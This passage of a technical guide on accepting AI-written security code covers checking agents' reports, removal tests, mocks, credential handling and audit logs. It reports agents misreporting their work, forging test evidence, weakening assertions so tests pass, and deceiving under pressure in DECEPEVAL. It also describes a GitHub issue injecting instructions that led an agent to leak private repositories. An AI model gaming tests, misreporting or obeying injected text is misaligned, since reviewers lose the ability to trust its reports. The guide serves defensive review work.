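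Mehta also tested two instructions in a further 750 runs. Asking the agent to state its understanding of the bug before editing left the share of fixed bugs almost unchanged, at 64.8% for Claude and 46.0% for GPT-5. When asked to write a failing test first, GPT-5 fixed 44.0% of bugs, although its silent failures fell from 19 bugs to 16. The results show that agents can be consistently wrong about a task, but not how often that leads to a misleading report, because Mehta measured patches rather than written reports. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tested.

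An outside observer can rarely tell why an agent's report is wrong. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety incidents that users of coding tools had reported on GitHub. They labelled 86 as deception, meaning an unsupported claim to have done something, and 53 as fabrication, which also involves forged evidence such as a fake test log. They state that these labels describe what the agent produced, not what it intended. In one incident, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to modify existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then claimed to have reverted it and reported that a comparison showed no changes, although the changes were still there. The incident doesn't establish whether the model was misleading the developer or had lost track of the file. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine a cause for about half of the misreporting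 they found.

A reviewer can decide whether to accept the code without determining the agent's intent. The decision depends on whether the evidence supports the agent's claim and whether that claim matches the requirement. For the request-size cap, the evidence supports the claim, but the claim doesn't match R1, which specifies a limit of five login attempts in 15 minutes.

### Checking the report claim by claim

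The reviewer first splits the report into claims that could each be true or false independently. For each claim, the agent has to supply the command it ran, the full output and the version of the code the command ran against. The reviewer then checks that this evidence concerns the same part of the system and the same conditions as the claim.

For the account service, suppose the agent supplies this in support of "rate limiting and audit logging are in place":

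```
$ git status --short
$ git rev-parse --short HEAD
7c1e90b
$ pytest -v tests/test_login_limit.py tests/test_audit.py
tests/test_login_limit.py::test_sixth_attempt_refused PASSED
tests/test_audit.py::test_password_change_logged PASSED
2 passed in 0.34s
```

The first command printed nothing, so the folder had no uncommitted edits and `7c1e90b` identifies the code under test. The reviewer confirms that this is also the commit awaiting approval. If the agent had edited the limiter after running the tests, the results would apply to an older version.

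Next, the reviewer reads the two tests. The login test starts a single copy of the service, which keeps its count in memory. The audit test changes a password and looks for an event in a stand-in for the real event store. The claims then look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The service refuses a sixth login attempt within 15 minutes (R1) | Login test | Supported for one copy |
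| All eight copies share one count (R1) | None | Unsupported |
| If the shared count is unavailable, each copy counts alone and alerts the engineer (R2) | None | Unsupported |
| A password change creates an audit event (A1) | Audit test | Supported with the stand-in store |
| Logins, failed logins, profile changes and account closures create events (A1) | None | Unsupported |
| A password change fails if the service cannot store its event (A2) | None | Unsupported |

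The agent's sentence contains six claims, two of which have partial support. The other four may still be true, so the reviewer asks for the missing evidence or tests the behaviour directly. The two passing tests are weak evidence until the reviewer removes the control and confirms that they fail.

Yang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent claimed more than its test had shown. The agent tested a plugin's start-up against a mock client, a simple substitute for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but the plugin hung on the next real attempt.

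The output should come from the tool's own log or from a fresh run, since an agent can make up text that looks like test output. It should also be complete. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the summary line, which gave the number of files checked and ended with "No fixes applied". Based on that line, the agent told the user that everything was clean. But the same line can appear when the checker has found errors, and a later check found an error.

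A report may also omit a requirement. If the agent writes nothing about ending tokens at logout (C3), there is no claim to split or check. So the reviewer also goes through the requirement list and treats every row without a claim as unsupported. Yang and colleagues recommend that reviewers who are short of time concentrate on claims that determine what people merge, deploy or build on.

An agent can make its report easier to check by narrowing its claims. Yang and colleagues suggest that each important claim name the code version, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. For the account service, the agent might write, "At commit 7c1e90b, one copy refuses a sixth login attempt, using a count in memory. I have not tested a shared count across copies." Unlike "rate limiting may be incomplete", this wording shows what the agent did complete. The researchers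 have not tested whether such reports lead to better decisions.

### Automating part of the check

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare a report's claims with the session's records up to that point. Its instructions draw on the four categories, and it returns a judgment on each claim with supporting evidence. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

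They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. The main score, macro-F1, averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, so a detector can't score well by approving every claim.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims that it flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |

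Together, the accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. Simply asking a strong model whether a report is accurate would have missed about 40% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 13% for FaithDetector. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the categories, because the two methods also differed in other ways. The researchers also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

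Some of FaithDetector's alarms were overcautious. In one session, an agent claimed that installing packages had created a lock file, which records exact package versions. The file had been absent before and the installation succeeded, so the annotators accepted the claim as a normal result of the command. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked that the file existed. Flagging an unchecked lock file probably wastes the reviewer's time, but the same strictness would be useful for a claim that an audit event had been stored.

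## Testing whether a control is present and working

After a reviewer has checked each claim in the agent's report, some requirements will still have no evidence, and others will be supported only by tests of unknown quality. The reviewer can settle most of these by examining the code and the running service. The same five steps apply to credentials, audit events, request limits and deployment rules.

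1. Find the control. Search for the code that implements the requirement. If there is none, check whether a gateway or a cloud setting does the job instead.
2. Trace every path. List each route, background job and script that the control should protect, and confirm that each one calls it.
3. Send a request that the control must refuse or record.
4. Break whatever the control relies on, such as a database, and send the request again to see whether the control fails open.
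5. Run a removal test, using a scratch copy of the code.

Steps 3 and 4 need a test environment that resembles production, since step 4 involves deliberately causing an outage.

### From the source file to the running service

Step 1 establishes only that the code exists. It would not have caught the rate limiters that DryRun Security's three agents wrote and never connected. For step 2, the reviewer needs a list of entry points from some source other than the control's own code. Most web frameworks can print their routes, and the reviewer adds WebSocket channels, scheduled jobs and administrators' scripts. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which classifies ways in which the parts of generated programs fail to fit together, expresses the goal as a rule:

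∀ r ∈ R : guarded_by(r, M)

The rule requires guards on every security-critical route, so a single unguarded route breaks it. The paper reports that language models wire middleware incorrectly even when their code is syntactically correct.

A control can also be in the right place and never run. In 2014, a duplicated line in Apple's encryption code made the program skip its check of a server's signature. Van Deursen explains in *Learning from Apple's #gotofail Security Bug* that the code's structure made it hard to test function by function, but the whole system was easy to test from outside. The security engineer Adam Langley put up a website that a correct device would refuse to load, so any device that loaded it had the bug.

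In step 3, the request should be valid in every respect except the one under test. To test the ownership check, one user logs in normally and sends a well-formed change to another user's profile. If the sender's token had also expired, the service would refuse the request whether or not the ownership check worked. The reviewer should also send a permitted request, because a service that refuses everything passes any refusal test. An audit control doesn't refuse requests, so the reviewer tests it by changing a password and checking that the event appears where the fraud detector reads it.

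For step 4, an engineer testing R2 stops the shared login counter and sends six attempts for one account to a single copy of the service. The copy should process five, refuse the sixth and alert the on-call engineer. To test A2, the engineer stops the event store, tries to change a password and confirms that the old password still works. Code like this would fail the R2 test:

```python
try:
    limiter.check(account)
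except Exception:
    pass
```

A programmer might add the last two lines to keep logins working during an outage. But if `check` refuses an attempt by raising an exception, those lines also discard the refusal, so the limiter never blocks a login attempt. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* describes overbroad exception handling as a characteristic pattern in model-written code.

### A token-expiry check that no test protects

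The first four steps show whether a control works today. A removal test shows whether the test suite would catch a later change that took the control out. Suppose the payments team wants tokens to expire after a day, and the company adds this to its requirement list as C6. The agent writes this code:

```python
def verify_token(request):
    token = decode(request.token)   # refuses a bad signature
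    if token.user is None or token.expires < time.time():
        raise Refused
    return token.user
```

It also writes three tests:

```python
def test_valid_token():
    assert verify_token(request_with(ana, expires=TOMORROW)) == ana

def test_token_without_user():
    with pytest.raises(Refused):
        verify_token(request_with(None, expires=TOMORROW))

def test_expired_token(mocker):
    mocker.patch("profile.verify_token", side_effect=Refused)
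    assert client.post("/profile").status_code == 401
```

All three tests pass. Together they run every line of `verify_token` and take both branches of the `if` statement, so line and branch coverage are both 100%.

The reviewer now deletes `or token.expires < time.time()` and runs the tests again. All three still pass. The first two use tokens that have a day left. The third's name suggests that it tests expiry, but `mocker.patch` replaces `verify_token` with a stand-in that rejects every token, so the test only checks that the profile page returns the correct error code after a rejection. If a later edit removed the expiry check, these tests would still pass, and a stolen token would keep working after it expired.

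A better third test uses the real function and a token that is valid apart from its date:

```python
def test_expired_token():
    with pytest.raises(Refused):
        verify_token(request_with(ana, expires=YESTERDAY))
```

This test passes with the check in place and fails without it. The reviewer confirms both results and restores the check.

Mutation-testing tools automate the same idea and report the share of their changes that made a test fail, but a high share can be misleading. In `verify_token`, a tool might reverse the `<`, turn `or` into `and`, or change `is None` to `is not None`. The three original tests catch all of those changes but miss the deletion of the expiry check. A reviewer should therefore delete each required control individually rather than rely on an overall score.

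A mutation tool also cannot delete a control that the agent never wrote. A commenter on John D. Cook's blog who had built such a tool wrote that mutation tools had not been very good at signalling faults of omission. The reviewer therefore still needs the requirement list and step 1.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project whose operator did not trust a test just because it passed. The project recreated particular failures and confirmed that the corresponding checks failed. In the same project, one audit stopped running without producing a failure, and a report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned results, so missing checks were left out of the total. After a removal test, it is worth confirming that the suite ran the expected number of tests.

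The reviewer should also make the deletion personally or with a script, rather than rely on the agent's word that it has done so. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on coding tasks with visible tests and hidden checks. A language model judged whether each run was deceptive, for example because the agent had exploited the tests and presented the task as solved. With routine instructions, the share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 1.6% to 22.2% across models. When the researchers added pressure, rewards, weak oversight or conflicting goals, it ranged from 10.65% to 68.1%. They designed those conditions to provoke deception, so the higher figures don't describe ordinary work, but they are a reason to keep some refusal tests where the agent can't see them.

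### What coverage can and cannot show

If the agent had left the expiry condition out from the start, the coverage figure would still have been 100%, because coverage counts only code that exists. Google Testing Blog's *TotT* (2008) illustrates this with a function that can return a fatal error, a recoverable error or success. The program handles the fatal error and treats any other result as success, so it has no code for recovering. Two tests, one for the fatal error and one for success, execute every line. A third test for the recoverable error would expose the bug without raising coverage, so a team that prunes tests which add no coverage would delete it.

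The post cites Brian Marick's paper *How to Misuse Code Coverage*. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) describes coding, design and requirements omissions. An agent that ignores C6 makes a coding omission, and designers who give tokens no expiry date make a design omission. The company's original list of eleven requirements had no row for expiry, which is a requirements omission. None of the five steps would have found it, because they all start from the list.

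Comparing the list with outside standards can reveal some of these gaps. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* compared the project's accumulated checks with 84 items drawn from OWASP's API security risks, MITRE's most dangerous weaknesses and US health-privacy rules. The checks covered 69 of the items, a good result given that they grew out of incidents and reviews. Each of the other 15 had been either overlooked or deliberately skipped.

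Existing test suites can have similar gaps. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) took commits from open-source projects, replaced the human-written code with model-written code and reran the projects' tests. The study concluded that failures could go unnoticed because the suites lacked the relevant tests, and it included a manual inspection of all 212 commits. In some of the incorrect ones, the model had returned the code unchanged, which a test suite can't detect if it already passed before the fix.

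Coverage is more useful for disconnected controls. If the tests send requests through the real routes and never reach `require_owner()`, the coverage report will mark that function as unexecuted, and the reviewer can return to step 2. A test that calls the function directly would mark it as executed and hide the problem. Batchelder's *Flaws in coverage measurement* quotes Marick's advice that coverage tools should "enhance thought, not replace it".

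### Stand-ins that always succeed

The stand-in for `verify_token` always refused. Stand-ins that always succeed can hide the absence of a whole component. Developers call these objects mocks and use them in place of databases, payment gateways and other parts that are slow or unavailable during a test. A stub sets what the mock returns. A mock assertion checks how the program used it, for example whether it called the mock exactly once. This test has a mock and a stub but no mock assertion:

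```python
def test_password_change(mocker):
    store = mocker.patch("accounts.event_store")
    store.save.return_value = True
    assert change_password(ana, "a new password")
```

The test passes even if `change_password` never calls the event store. Adding `store.save.assert_called_once()` at the end would catch that. But the test would still pass if the real store rejected every event, or if nobody had set one up. To catch those faults, the reviewer needs the real store, as in step 3.

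In *Executable but Unfaithful*, Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how well models and agents write these objects. They removed the mocks, stubs and mock assertions from 165 test suites for Java and Python projects, then had six models and three coding agents write replacements. All three agents (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro, also one of the six models tested alone. The agents could run the tests and repair their work, while a standalone model answered once.

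Repair made the tests more likely to pass. On the Java tasks, DeepSeek alone produced passing tests 44.1% of the time, compared with 71.19% to 88.65% for the agents. The researchers then looked for differences between the tests that ran and the reference versions. The table gives the most common kind of error as a share of the flawed suites.

| System | Most common error | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
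| DeepSeek alone | Missing or wrong stub | 71.43% | 68.75% |
| Agents using DeepSeek | Missing or weakened mock assertion | 66.67% | 81.54% |

In both languages, more than 44% of the agents' flawed suites lacked an assertion entirely. Ning and colleagues attribute this to the repair process, in which agents often weaken or drop a strict check to make a failing test pass. In one task from the monitoring project Zipkin, the reference test required exactly two calls to a function. Claude Code first asserted one call, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to "at least once", which passed but could no longer detect a third, unwanted call.

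These percentages are less precise than they look. The categories overlap because a suite can contain several kinds of error. The paper refers to 660 failures, but 660 is the total number of attempts by the four systems, and some of those attempts never produced a working test. The paper doesn't give the counts behind the percentages, but all the Java shares for DeepSeek alone are multiples of one-seventh, so they may come from as few as seven suites.

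The same study includes something close to a removal test. The researchers used a model to plant faults in the projects' code, including deleted calls such as `audit.record(id)`. They kept only the faults that the reference tests detected solely through mock assertions. On the Java tasks, the agents' passing tests caught between 60% and 71% of these faults. The range covers deleted calls and four other kinds of fault, such as duplicated calls and wrong arguments, so it isn't a detection rate for missing audit events. Still, a reviewer who deletes an audit call from agent-tested code has a fair chance of seeing every test pass.

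Giving the agents ten minutes per suite instead of five produced more passing tests, but the assertions were no better. The problem may be growing, since Ning and colleagues cite an analysis of over 1.2 million commits that found coding agents added mocks more often than people did. When reviewing an agent's tests, it makes sense to start with those that mock a control, or something a control relies on, and see what each still checks.

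### Scanners, probes and language-model reviewers

A company with dozens of services will want to automate some of this work. The three main kinds of tool have different weaknesses.

| Tool | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static scanner, which reads code without running it | Dangerous lines, and absent controls for which someone has written a rule | Controls without a rule, and protection outside the source code |
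| Running probe, which sends requests to the service | Whether the service refuses or records a request, wherever the control is | Routes and faults that nobody tries, and weak tests |
| Language-model reviewer | Differences between the code and a written requirement | Requirements that nobody supplied, and mistakes that the author model would also make |

A scanner can detect a missing control if it has a rule describing what should be there. CodeQL's rule for missing rate limits works this way, and so would a check based on the guard rule from step 2. But a scanner that reads only the account service will raise a false alarm if the company limits requests at its gateway. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites research in which static tools did poorly on problems that depend on context. In a study cited by *SeRe* (2026), combining scanners detected more vulnerabilities, but 76% of the warnings were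 irrelevant. Simple text patterns can also pass code they should fail, as Vanta's pattern scorer did.

A probe avoids the gateway problem because it checks only the result, but it covers only the requests it sends. Six login attempts will show whether the service enforces a limit of five. If the sixth succeeds, the limiter may be missing, or the service may be running as eight copies that each keep their own count. To find out which, the reviewer has to send more requests or go back to the code.

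Language-model reviewers can check code that no static-analysis rule covers. *SecureReviewer* cites a study in which they outperformed static tools at finding security defects, although their accuracy and grasp of context were still limited. They seem to do better when told what to look for. In an example from *iCodeReviewer* (2025), a program failed to release memory when it handled an error. Models asked only to list possible weaknesses missed the relevant ones. Given a list of categories to check, Qwen-2.5 identified the missing release but gave the wrong line and missed another weakness in the program. This single example involves an older model and a memory defect, so it can't provide a detection rate for missing access checks or audit events. It does suggest giving the reviewing model the list of requirements and having it cite the code that meets each one.

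The model will make errors in both directions. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that models judging code from a written requirement alone may accept faulty code, or reject correct code because they have inferred a constraint that doesn't exist. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, but concedes that a reviewer from the same model family as the author may have the same blind spots. It also notes that unsure human reviewers usually say so, whereas a model may simply approve the change. The paper recommends a model specialised in security for the final check, which may help with known kinds of vulnerability, but that model still needs to be told that this company requires an audit event for every profile change.

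A company can test its automated review tools with the same deletions it uses for removal tests. An engineer makes several copies of code that has passed all five steps, deletes one control from each copy and submits the copies for automated review. The share of deletions that a tool reports is its detection rate for the controls the company cares about. The engineer should also submit some untouched copies, because otherwise a tool that always reports a missing control would get a perfect score.

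## Accepting credential handling

The account service handles users' passwords, the tokens their browsers carry, and two keys of its own, one for signing those tokens and one for sending password-reset emails through an outside provider. Some of the controls on these credentials matter only months after release. The five-step method can show that the service checks tokens correctly today, but on release day an email key that nobody will ever revoke works just as well as one that expires in a month. The reviewer therefore has to follow each credential from the time someone issues it until it stops working.

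### A checklist for a credential's life

| Stage | What an agent tends to leave out | How the omission looks in code | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | A separate, unpredictable credential for each user or service | `random.choice()` instead of Python's `secrets` module, or one key shared by three services | Read the line that generates the credential, then match every valid key to one owner |
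| Storage | A slow, salted password hash, and a secret store for keys | `sha256(password)` or `API_KEY = "..."` | Look at the stored value, and scan the repository with its history |
| Narrow scope | Limits on what the credential permits | `scopes=["*"]`, or no scope argument | Use the credential for something its owner doesn't need |
| Expiry | An end date | `create_key(name)` with no lifetime | Present an expired credential |
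| Rotation | Cancelling the old key | `create_key` with no matching `revoke_key` | Run the job twice and count the valid keys |
| Revocation | A way to end a token early | A logout that only deletes the browser's cookie | Copy a token, log out and present the copy |
| Exclusion from logs | Removing secrets before logging | `log.info(request.headers)` | Log in with a made-up password, trigger an error and search every log for it |
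| Refusal to start | An error when a secret is missing | `os.environ.get("SIGNING_KEY", "dev-secret")` | Start the service with the variable unset, then empty |

The company's requirement list already covers password storage (C1), a missing signing key (C2), token revocation (C3) and token expiry (C6). An engineer would have to add rows for the other stages and for the email key.

Researchers have measured some of these omissions better than others. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had five AI coding assistants each write a small login application, and checked whether sessions expired. When they asked only for a production-ready application, two of the five programs limited the total length of a session and none logged out idle users. When they added the word "secure", one program had an idle limit. When the prompt included rules from NIST's authentication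 guidelines, all five programs limited total session length and four had an idle limit. The fifth gained an idle limit after the researchers told the assistant to audit its code against the rules. Each assistant wrote only one program per prompt.

Naming a standard in the request doesn't guarantee strict settings. GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 set a 24-hour session limit when the request contained the word "secure", but a 30-day limit when it contained the NIST rules. The 30 days probably came from those rules, which recommend a new login every 30 days at the lowest of three assurance levels. That seems too long for tokens that authorise payments, so the requirement list should set its own limit, as C6 does.

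All 20 programs in the study cleared the session at logout, but that doesn't necessarily revoke it. Flask, the web framework they used, keeps session data in a signed cookie in the browser by default. In a program that keeps this default, logging out removes the cookie from that browser but doesn't invalidate a copy that an attacker has already taken. The account service's tokens have the same weakness if the payments service checks only their signature and expiry date. To test C3, the reviewer copies a token, logs out and tries to make a payment with the copy.

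The evidence on credential scope comes mostly from incidents. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a malicious GitHub issue caused an agent to publish the contents of private repositories. The agent's token covered every repository its user could access. The example company would make a similar mistake if it gave the fraud detector the database administrator's password, because the detector only needs to read audit events. A broad credential never causes a permission error during development, so nothing prompts developers to narrow it. To check the scope, the reviewer can log in with the fraud detector's credential and try to delete an audit event, which the database should refuse.

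Secrets usually reach logs through debugging lines, such as an error handler that prints the whole request. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes another route, in which a program prints a credential and the agent running it takes that output into its context. Detectors that search source code for secrets don't detect this kind of leak, so the search for the made-up password should include the agent's session transcripts.

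### Why secrets end up in the code

A hardcoded secret lets a developer who asked for a login page run the code and see it work without setting up a secret store first.

Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared 411 programs by nine open-weight models with 117 answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Pattern searches found a hardcoded secret in 36% of the model-written programs checked for one, and a hardcoded application key in 50%. They found neither in the human answers. The models' programs averaged 50 lines and the human answers 14. Rashidi attributes the difference to completeness, since a complete program has to supply every value, whereas a short answer leaves the configuration to the reader. If so, the comparison is weak evidence that people are more careful, because many of the human answers had no place for a credential.

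The models could produce safer code. When the task was to load an API key, all 12 of their programs read it from the environment or a secret store. The models hardcoded secrets when the task was about something else, such as logging in through another company's account. This resembles the specification failures that Farinha describes. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) offers a similar explanation for misused security functions in Java, namely that task descriptions state the goal and leave credential handling implicit.

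Generated code sometimes includes an insecure setting next to a comment about how to fix it. One program in Rashidi's collection sets its signing key to `"your-secret-key"` and adds a note about using environment variables in production. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that some generated programs similarly turned on Flask's debug mode beside a comment about turning it off for production. A reviewer can search for phrases like "in production" and "replace with" to find controls that are described in comments but missing from the code.

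An agent can also find someone else's secret and pass it on. In one task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, an agent had to finish a machine-learning project and push it to GitLab. It printed a file of planted credentials and called them "not relevant". It also read a script with a hardcoded API key. It then pushed a planted key to GitLab, checked the list of files there and treated the task as complete.

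The account service's `"dev-secret"` fallback may have a slightly different origin. Agents often work in a sandbox where nobody has set the production secrets. A service that refuses to start there fails every test, and a default value fixes all those failures in one line. It is safer to have the test setup generate a key of its own and keep the service strict:

```python
SIGNING_KEY = os.environ["SIGNING_KEY"]
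if len(SIGNING_KEY) < 32:
    raise SystemExit("SIGNING_KEY is too short")
```

If the variable is unset, Python raises an error before the service accepts any requests. The length check catches an empty value.

A secret scanner may miss the fallback. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report from a company that sells secret scanning, describes a filter that discards some test and dummy credentials to reduce false alarms. That is reasonable for a string that grants no access, but `"dev-secret"` can end up signing real tokens.

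### A rotation job that always succeeds

Suppose the company asks an agent to replace the email provider's key every month. The agent writes this job:

```python
def rotate_key():
    new = provider.create_key("account-service")
    vault.write("email_key", new.secret)
    log.info("Key rotation succeeded")
```

Each monthly run creates a working key, stores it and reports success. The account service starts using the new key and reset emails keep going out, but creating a key at this provider doesn't cancel the previous one. The service launched with one key, so after 12 monthly runs 13 keys are valid and only one is in use.

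Companies rotate keys to limit how long a stolen one is useful. This job leaves the old keys working, so someone who copied the first key in January can still send email as the company in December. The company is arguably worse off than if it had never rotated the key, because it now has 13 working keys that could leak instead of one.

A functional test would run the job, send an email and pass. To expose the omission, the reviewer runs the job twice in a test account and tries the original key, which the provider should refuse. The reviewer also asks the provider for a list of valid keys, since the company's own secret store shows only the newest. A corrected job could look like this:

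```python
def rotate_key():
    old = provider.list_keys("account-service")
    new = provider.create_key("account-service")
    vault.write("email_key", new.secret)
    wait_until_all_copies_use(new.id)
    for key in old:
        provider.revoke_key(key.id)
    valid = provider.list_keys("account-service")
    if [key.id for key in valid] != [new.id]:
        raise RotationFailed
    log.info("Key rotation succeeded")
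```

If the job revoked the old key without waiting, any of the eight copies still using it would stop sending email. If a copy never switches to the new key, the wait should time out and the job should fail. Because of the comparison at the end, the job reports success only if the provider confirms that one key is left.

The first run of this version would also revoke the 13 keys that had built up. Before that run, an engineer should check when each key was last used, in case a forgotten script depends on one. According to GitGuardian, fear of breaking something is a common reason companies don't revoke leaked keys. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

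### What the leak counts show

GitGuardian found a record 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Ganesan cites the figure as evidence that static secrets remain the norm. However, GitGuardian also reports that the number of public commits grew by 43%, so the average commit contained slightly fewer secrets than the year before.

The count also depends on the method. GitGuardian originally counted 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but after improving its filter and reprocessing the older data, it now puts the figure at about 21 million. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes the earlier count as a vendor measurement rather than a census, and notes that detecting a secret doesn't establish that it was live.

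GitGuardian's comparison of AI-assisted and other commits covered one AI tool, Claude Code. It reports that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, level with the human rate. On its web page for the report, GitGuardian presents the doubled rate as a finding about "AI-assisted commits" in general and doesn't mention that the gap had closed.

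These figures are not quite consistent, because a yearly rate of 3.2% means at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, which is higher than the rate for the worst month. GitGuardian doesn't explain the difference, but it may have used different filters or sets of commits for the two calculations. The 3.2% is therefore best treated as approximate.

Secrets turned up more often in commits carrying Claude Code's label, at least for part of 2025, but the comparison can't show that the model caused the difference. From April, those commits were on average about twice as long as the others, although the gap in size had also closed by the end of the year. A commit with twice as many lines has more places for a secret, so the rate per line may have been about the same. The people and projects may have differed too. More than half of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit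 that year, and if beginners relied more on Claude Code, their inexperience would raise the rate of secrets in its commits.

The labels are also unreliable. GitGuardian identifies AI-assisted commits by bot accounts or by a co-author line in the commit message. A developer can delete that line, so some of the "human" commits probably contain AI-written code, which would obscure the real difference. A person also usually decides what to commit, and GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a simple tool failure. The later decline followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, but the number of Claude Code commits was also growing quickly, so a change in who used the tool could explain some of the decline.

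*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which did not come from a scanner vendor, found a different result for agents as a group. The study searched pull requests (proposed code changes) opened by five agents and by people between December 2024 and July 2025. Patterns resembling hardcoded credentials appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. The share was 0.5% for Codex and Cursor and 3.3% for Claude Code.

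The Claude Code figure is based on about eight of 241 pull requests, and Claude Code's pull requests were much larger than people's, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52. Claude Code's rate was above the human rate in both datasets in early to mid-2025, before the gap closed in GitGuardian's data. Kraishan's figures suggest that other agents did not exceed the human rate. Neither dataset covers missing expiry, rotation or revocation, because both searches looked for secrets in the code.

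### Orders about credentials, and comments that contradict them

A company might respond by ordering its agents never to hardcode credentials. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested how well agents follow such orders. They gave an agent an instruction file and 12 coding tasks in an authentication system, in random order. In one version of the file, they told the agent to put test-account passwords in the code. In the other, they listed the same passwords but told the agent to fetch them from a secrets manager and never copy them into the code.

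In half of the runs, the code contained comments opposing the order, including one written as a security reviewer's note against adding hardcoded passwords. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs for each combination, and searched the code for the listed passwords after every task.

| Order to the agent | No opposing comments | Opposing comments |
|---|---|---|
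| Hardcode the passwords | GPT-5 mini and Grok broke the order more often as the run went on | GPT-5 mini and Haiku broke the order more often as the run went on |
| Never hardcode them | Little drift | Little drift |

Pressure therefore made two of the models disobey an order to do something insecure, while the models mostly obeyed the order to protect the passwords. In a related experiment on a payment service, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to rely on a cached login instead of checking the token again. With comments urging security, by the ninth task it was disobeying that order in every run.

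Some of the violations may have been accidents, because the search counted a missing password as disobedience whether the agent had rejected the order or forgotten it. When a language model checked for deliberate violations, it did not confirm the violations in runs without opposing comments. The search is also a weak test of the protective order, because an agent could pass by leaving the passwords out without fetching them from the secrets manager.

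The tests used small codebases and small or fast models that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers admit that they contrived the orders to force a yes-or-no choice. The instruction file also repeated its rule with an example for each of the 12 modules, so the results may not apply to a rule stated in a single line of a long file. They also don't show what agents do when nobody has mentioned credentials.

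Protective instructions did not always work either. In another of Saebo and colleagues' experiments, comments about data quality led Grok to export user records without anonymising them, against explicit instructions. Anyone who can commit code can write such a comment. A reviewer should therefore scan for secrets even when the agent was told not to hardcode them, and check the comments in the files it worked on for anything that contradicts its instructions.

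## Accepting audit logging

Most programs write two kinds of log. A diagnostic log helps developers find out why software misbehaves. An audit log lets someone establish who did what and when. When a user changes a password, the account service might write one entry to each:

```
INFO accounts: update finished in 41 ms
{"time": "2026-10-07T09:14:02Z", "event": "password_changed",
 "user": "ana", "source": "203.0.113.7", "request": "8f2c"}
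```

The company can do without the first entry, and developers often turn such messages off or delete them after a few days. The second entry may be the only evidence of whose password changed. OWASP's *Logging Cheat Sheet* gives the payment-card industry's audit log as an example. An independent person must be able to use that log to reconstruct the original sequence of actions and identify who took each one.

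An agent asked to "add logging" may write only diagnostic messages, so a repository can contain hundreds of `log.info` calls and no audit log. A missing audit log is harder to make up for at the gateway than a missing rate limit, because the gateway usually has far less information than the application about the user and the action. MITRE's *CWE-778* defines insufficient logging as failing to record a security-critical event or leaving important details out of the record.

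### A checklist for an audit log

The company's requirement list has two rows on auditing. A1 names five kinds of event and three fields, and A2 makes a password change fail if the service can't store its event. OWASP's requirements go further. OWASP's *Log Content*, from an earlier edition of ASVS, adds access-control failures and rejected input to the events an application should record. OWASP's *Errors Logging and Auditing Architecture* asks for secure delivery to a separate system, preferably a remote one. A fuller list for the account service could look like this:

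| Part | What the service needs | Typical omission | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event types | An event for every action in A1, through every route | The mobile route saves a profile without an event | Trigger each action through each route |
| Refusals | An event for every refused request | The function returns before the audit call | Try to edit another user's profile |
| Fields | Time, user, actor, action, result, source address, request number | "Password changed", with no user | Reconstruct a session from its events alone |
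| Delivery | Storage outside the service, where the fraud detector reads | Each copy writes to its own local file | Look for the event in that storage |
| Protection | Storage that accepts new events but no edits | The service's credential can delete events | Try to delete one with that credential |
| Retention | At least a year | The storage deletes events after a few days | Read the production setting |
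| Alerts | An alarm when events stop | Nobody has set one up | Stop the events in a test environment |
| Safe content | No secrets, and one entry per event | The code copies user input into a line of text | Submit a made-up password and a username with a line break |

The `update_profile` function at the start of this reference fails the check in the second row. It calls `audit` only after saving a profile, so an attacker could try to edit thousands of other people's profiles without creating any audit events. OWASP's *Log Processing* requires a record of every refused access. Successes matter too because, as MITRE explains, successful logins provide a trail after someone takes over a real account, while failed ones can reveal password guessing.

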